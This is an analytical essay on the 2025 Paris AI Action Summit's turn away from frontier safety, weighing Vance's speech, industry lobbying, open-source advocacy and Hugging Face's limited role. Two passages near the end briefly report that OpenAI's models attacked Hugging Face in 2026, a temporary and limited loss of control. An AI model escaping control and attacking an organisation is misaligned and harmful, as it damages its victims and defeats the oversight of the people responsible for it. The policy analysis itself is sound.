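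People often attribute the summit's move away from safety to the Trump administration because of Vice President JD Vance's speech on the second day. Vance said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and argued that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (transcript in Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). But he also said this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (quoted in Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

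Vance also argued that when a dominant company calls for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. The French commission had made a similar argument a year earlier, and Delangue's warnings about concentrated power partly resemble it. The question is reasonable to ask about any proposed rule, but the argument is a weak general account of who wants AI regulation because, as Wildeford replied, large technology companies mostly lobby against such rules.

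The speech came too late to shape the final statement. EU ambassadors had the text before them on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025). The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that all member states had endorsed it by the evening of 6 February. American diplomats could have applied pressure earlier. *The Times*, cited in the RUSI commentary, reported that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. But the published text lists sustainability as a priority and refers to the UN several times. Since France ignored two of the three reported demands, it probably left out existential risk mainly by choice.

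Companies had a motive to turn the summit away from safety, and an audience for that message. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and Mensch made much the same point on stage. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings government leaders cared more about getting data centres than about safety. These remarks and meetings took place at the summit, so they don't show that companies had lobbied to change its agenda. Companies did have earlier opportunities to do so. According to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the co-chairs of the summit's working group on governance, the group met for seven months and included seven companies, 29 states and ten civil society organisations. It is unclear whether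 Hugging Face was one of the seven companies.

Industry lobbying and open-source advocacy also overlap. Mistral and Meta wanted light rules partly because they published their models' weights, so when either company argued for openness, it was also arguing for its own business interests. The same is true of Hugging Face. Mozilla, a non-profit, is a clearer case of advocacy, though it had its own projects to promote.

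Energy and open models gained attention in Paris, but Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of current harms was "notably muted". If people who cared about present harms had pushed frontier safety aside, bias, discrimination and workers' rights should have gained attention too. Within weeks the European Commission had dropped a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks but, according to Computer Weekly, stopped considering bias.

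The outcome was close to the reverse of what Mitchell and Luccioni had argued for. The summit advanced the parts of the open-source and public-interest agenda that suited governments seeking investment, such as free datasets, efficient models and national independence, but made little progress on the parts that would have restrained companies. Advocates of openness therefore supplied some of the new agenda's content, and their argument that openness is a form of safety helped governments defend it against critics. France had already begun the shift away from frontier safety and would very probably have continued it without them.

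### What Hugging Face added

A timeline helps to separate what Hugging Face could have influenced from what France had already settled:

| Date | Event | Hugging Face's known part |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Open letter on AI safety and openness | Chaumond and Jernite signed |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit, after which Macron decides to host one | None |
| March 2024 | French AI commission reports | None |
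| By mid-2024 | France widens the agenda and sets up working groups | None |
| 19 November 2024 | Columbia Convening | Jernite helped to prepare it |
| 29 November 2024 | France launches the Convergence AI challenges | Entered two projects |
| December 2024 | Openness workshop in Paris | Not on the list of participants |
| 12 December 2024 | France announces the 35 projects | Two of them |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office; DeepSeek releases R1 | Hosted R1's weights |
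| 4 to 6 February 2025 | EU states consider and endorse the final statement | None |
| 9 February 2025 | Open letter in support of Current AI | Delangue signed |
| 10 February 2025 | ROOST launches; projects go on show | Launch partner and exhibitor |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks; France publishes the statement | Signed the statement |

Nearly everything Hugging Face did for the summit came after France had changed the agenda. The exception is the 2023 letter, but it had more than 1,800 signatures, so two from Hugging Face can hardly have been decisive.

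Hugging Face's most direct link to the summit's outcome on safety is its signature on the final statement. In the version France released on 11 February, it is number 71 of 73 entries and the only company. The other non-governmental names include the Partnership on AI, Sciences Po and the European consumer organisation BEUC. Many readers would not have seen Hugging Face's name, because a later copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists only countries and two regional bodies.

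Hugging Face signed a statement that left out the dangers named at Bletchley. It is fair to criticize the company for this, though the statement also praised the earlier summits, and dozens of governments with far more responsibility for public safety signed it too. Hugging Face's signature gave the statement some industry support it would otherwise have lacked. The wording was settled in Europe several days earlier, and there is no public record of Hugging Face drafting or negotiating it.

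If Hugging Face had stayed away, the summit's five themes, the treatment of the Safety Report, Vance's speech and the absence of thresholds would almost certainly have been the same. ROOST would have launched with the same founders and money. France would have had to choose two other projects from more than 100 applications, and the summit's energy programme would have been noticeably thinner. Current AI's launch release would have promoted the backing of ten "leading industry figures" instead of eleven (Current AI, 2025), and Mistral and scikit-learn would have represented French open source in the press kit.

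This test can be too generous, because when many organisations push in the same direction, each can truthfully claim that the result would have been the same without it, even if together they made a difference. Hugging Face also had a slower influence that does not appear in a timeline of the summit. By making open models easy to publish and find, it had helped build the movement that Reich credited, and DeepSeek's rise would have been less visible without a central place to download its models. However, developers would probably have found another host, and running a popular website is not a campaign against frontier safety. Hugging Face contributed little to the summit's change of direction, despite its large contribution to the open-source movement.

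Public statements by Hugging Face's staff provide little evidence either way. Luccioni's television interview, Jernite's post on safety tools and the letter Delangue signed were not about the loss of frontier safety from the programme. Mitchell's earlier complaints about existential risk suggest that she would have welcomed less talk of extinction, but the paper she co-wrote that month against fully autonomous agents treated loss of control more seriously than anything the governments signed.

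### Whether the shift was a mistake

People who had worked on the earlier summits were angry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that "you cannot have innovation without safety", and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, complained that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. His institute had urged countries not to sign the statement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit "a missed opportunity" and wanted AI's risks to be central to the next one. Russell and Bengio made the same criticism but are academics, so Vance's suspicion of dominant companies doesn't apply to them, though it could apply to Amodei, who sells closed models.

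Others were pleased. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, described the tone of the earlier summits as "pessimistic and foreboding" in the institute's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that the summit would be remembered as the moment when AI became a public asset. Neither explained who would continue the work that the earlier summits had started.

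In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy (2025) made the most careful case for the shift. He argued that policymakers had used the loose term "AI safety" to avoid choosing between real risks and science fiction. The real risks, in his view, included disinformation, new kinds of cyberattack, and novices making chemical or biological weapons, and he wanted public institutes to test models for them. He thought the Paris summit gave governments a chance to drop extinction risk and concentrate on these, and he cited Britain's renamed institute as an example.

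Frontier safety covers most of the risks MacCarthy calls "real", so his essay argues against concern about existential risk, not against the field. The essay also describes the summit too favorably, since the final statement left out biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as extinction. MacCarthy regretted that Britain had refused to sign the statement, but Britain's stated objection was that it neglected national security, which includes those biological and cyber risks. His example of a sensible new focus came from the British government after the summit and did not result from the statement.

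He also counted loss of control among the far-fetched risks. That judgement now looks weaker than the rest of his essay, because the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was a real, though temporary and limited, loss of control.

A two-day summit can reasonably spend little time on extinction, but dropping the work on thresholds is much harder to defend. The governments had promised to do that work by the summit, and it didn't require anyone to believe that AI might end the world. France could have kept its five themes and still given ministers an afternoon to discuss when a model is too dangerous to release.

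Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want the next host to restore the old agenda. He thought that mixing extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would produce "watered down outputs" on all of them. He proposed separate channels for frontier safety that would involve security experts and focus narrowly on the most advanced models, partly because the Trump administration might accept that more easily than broad regulation.

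### After Paris

The wider agenda continued at the next summit, which India held in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit. Macron again made sovereignty a theme of his speech. Wildeford had expected this, because he thought India's approach to AI was close to France's. Work on frontier safety continued elsewhere, roughly as Ó hÉigeartaigh had proposed. The second full *International AI Safety Report* came out the same month, and companies kept revising their safety policies, which METR was by then comparing with guidance under the EU's AI Act.

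The mood changed before the agenda did. In February 2025 Wildeford had predicted that the consensus would change again within a year or so, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had written that a major security incident might make governments take the risks more seriously. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, a company that had mostly worked on other issues and was now the victim of a frontier safety problem. By November, Stanford HAI had summarised a new edition of AI100, a long-running study of AI, as finding that the technology had "outrun both expectations and governance".
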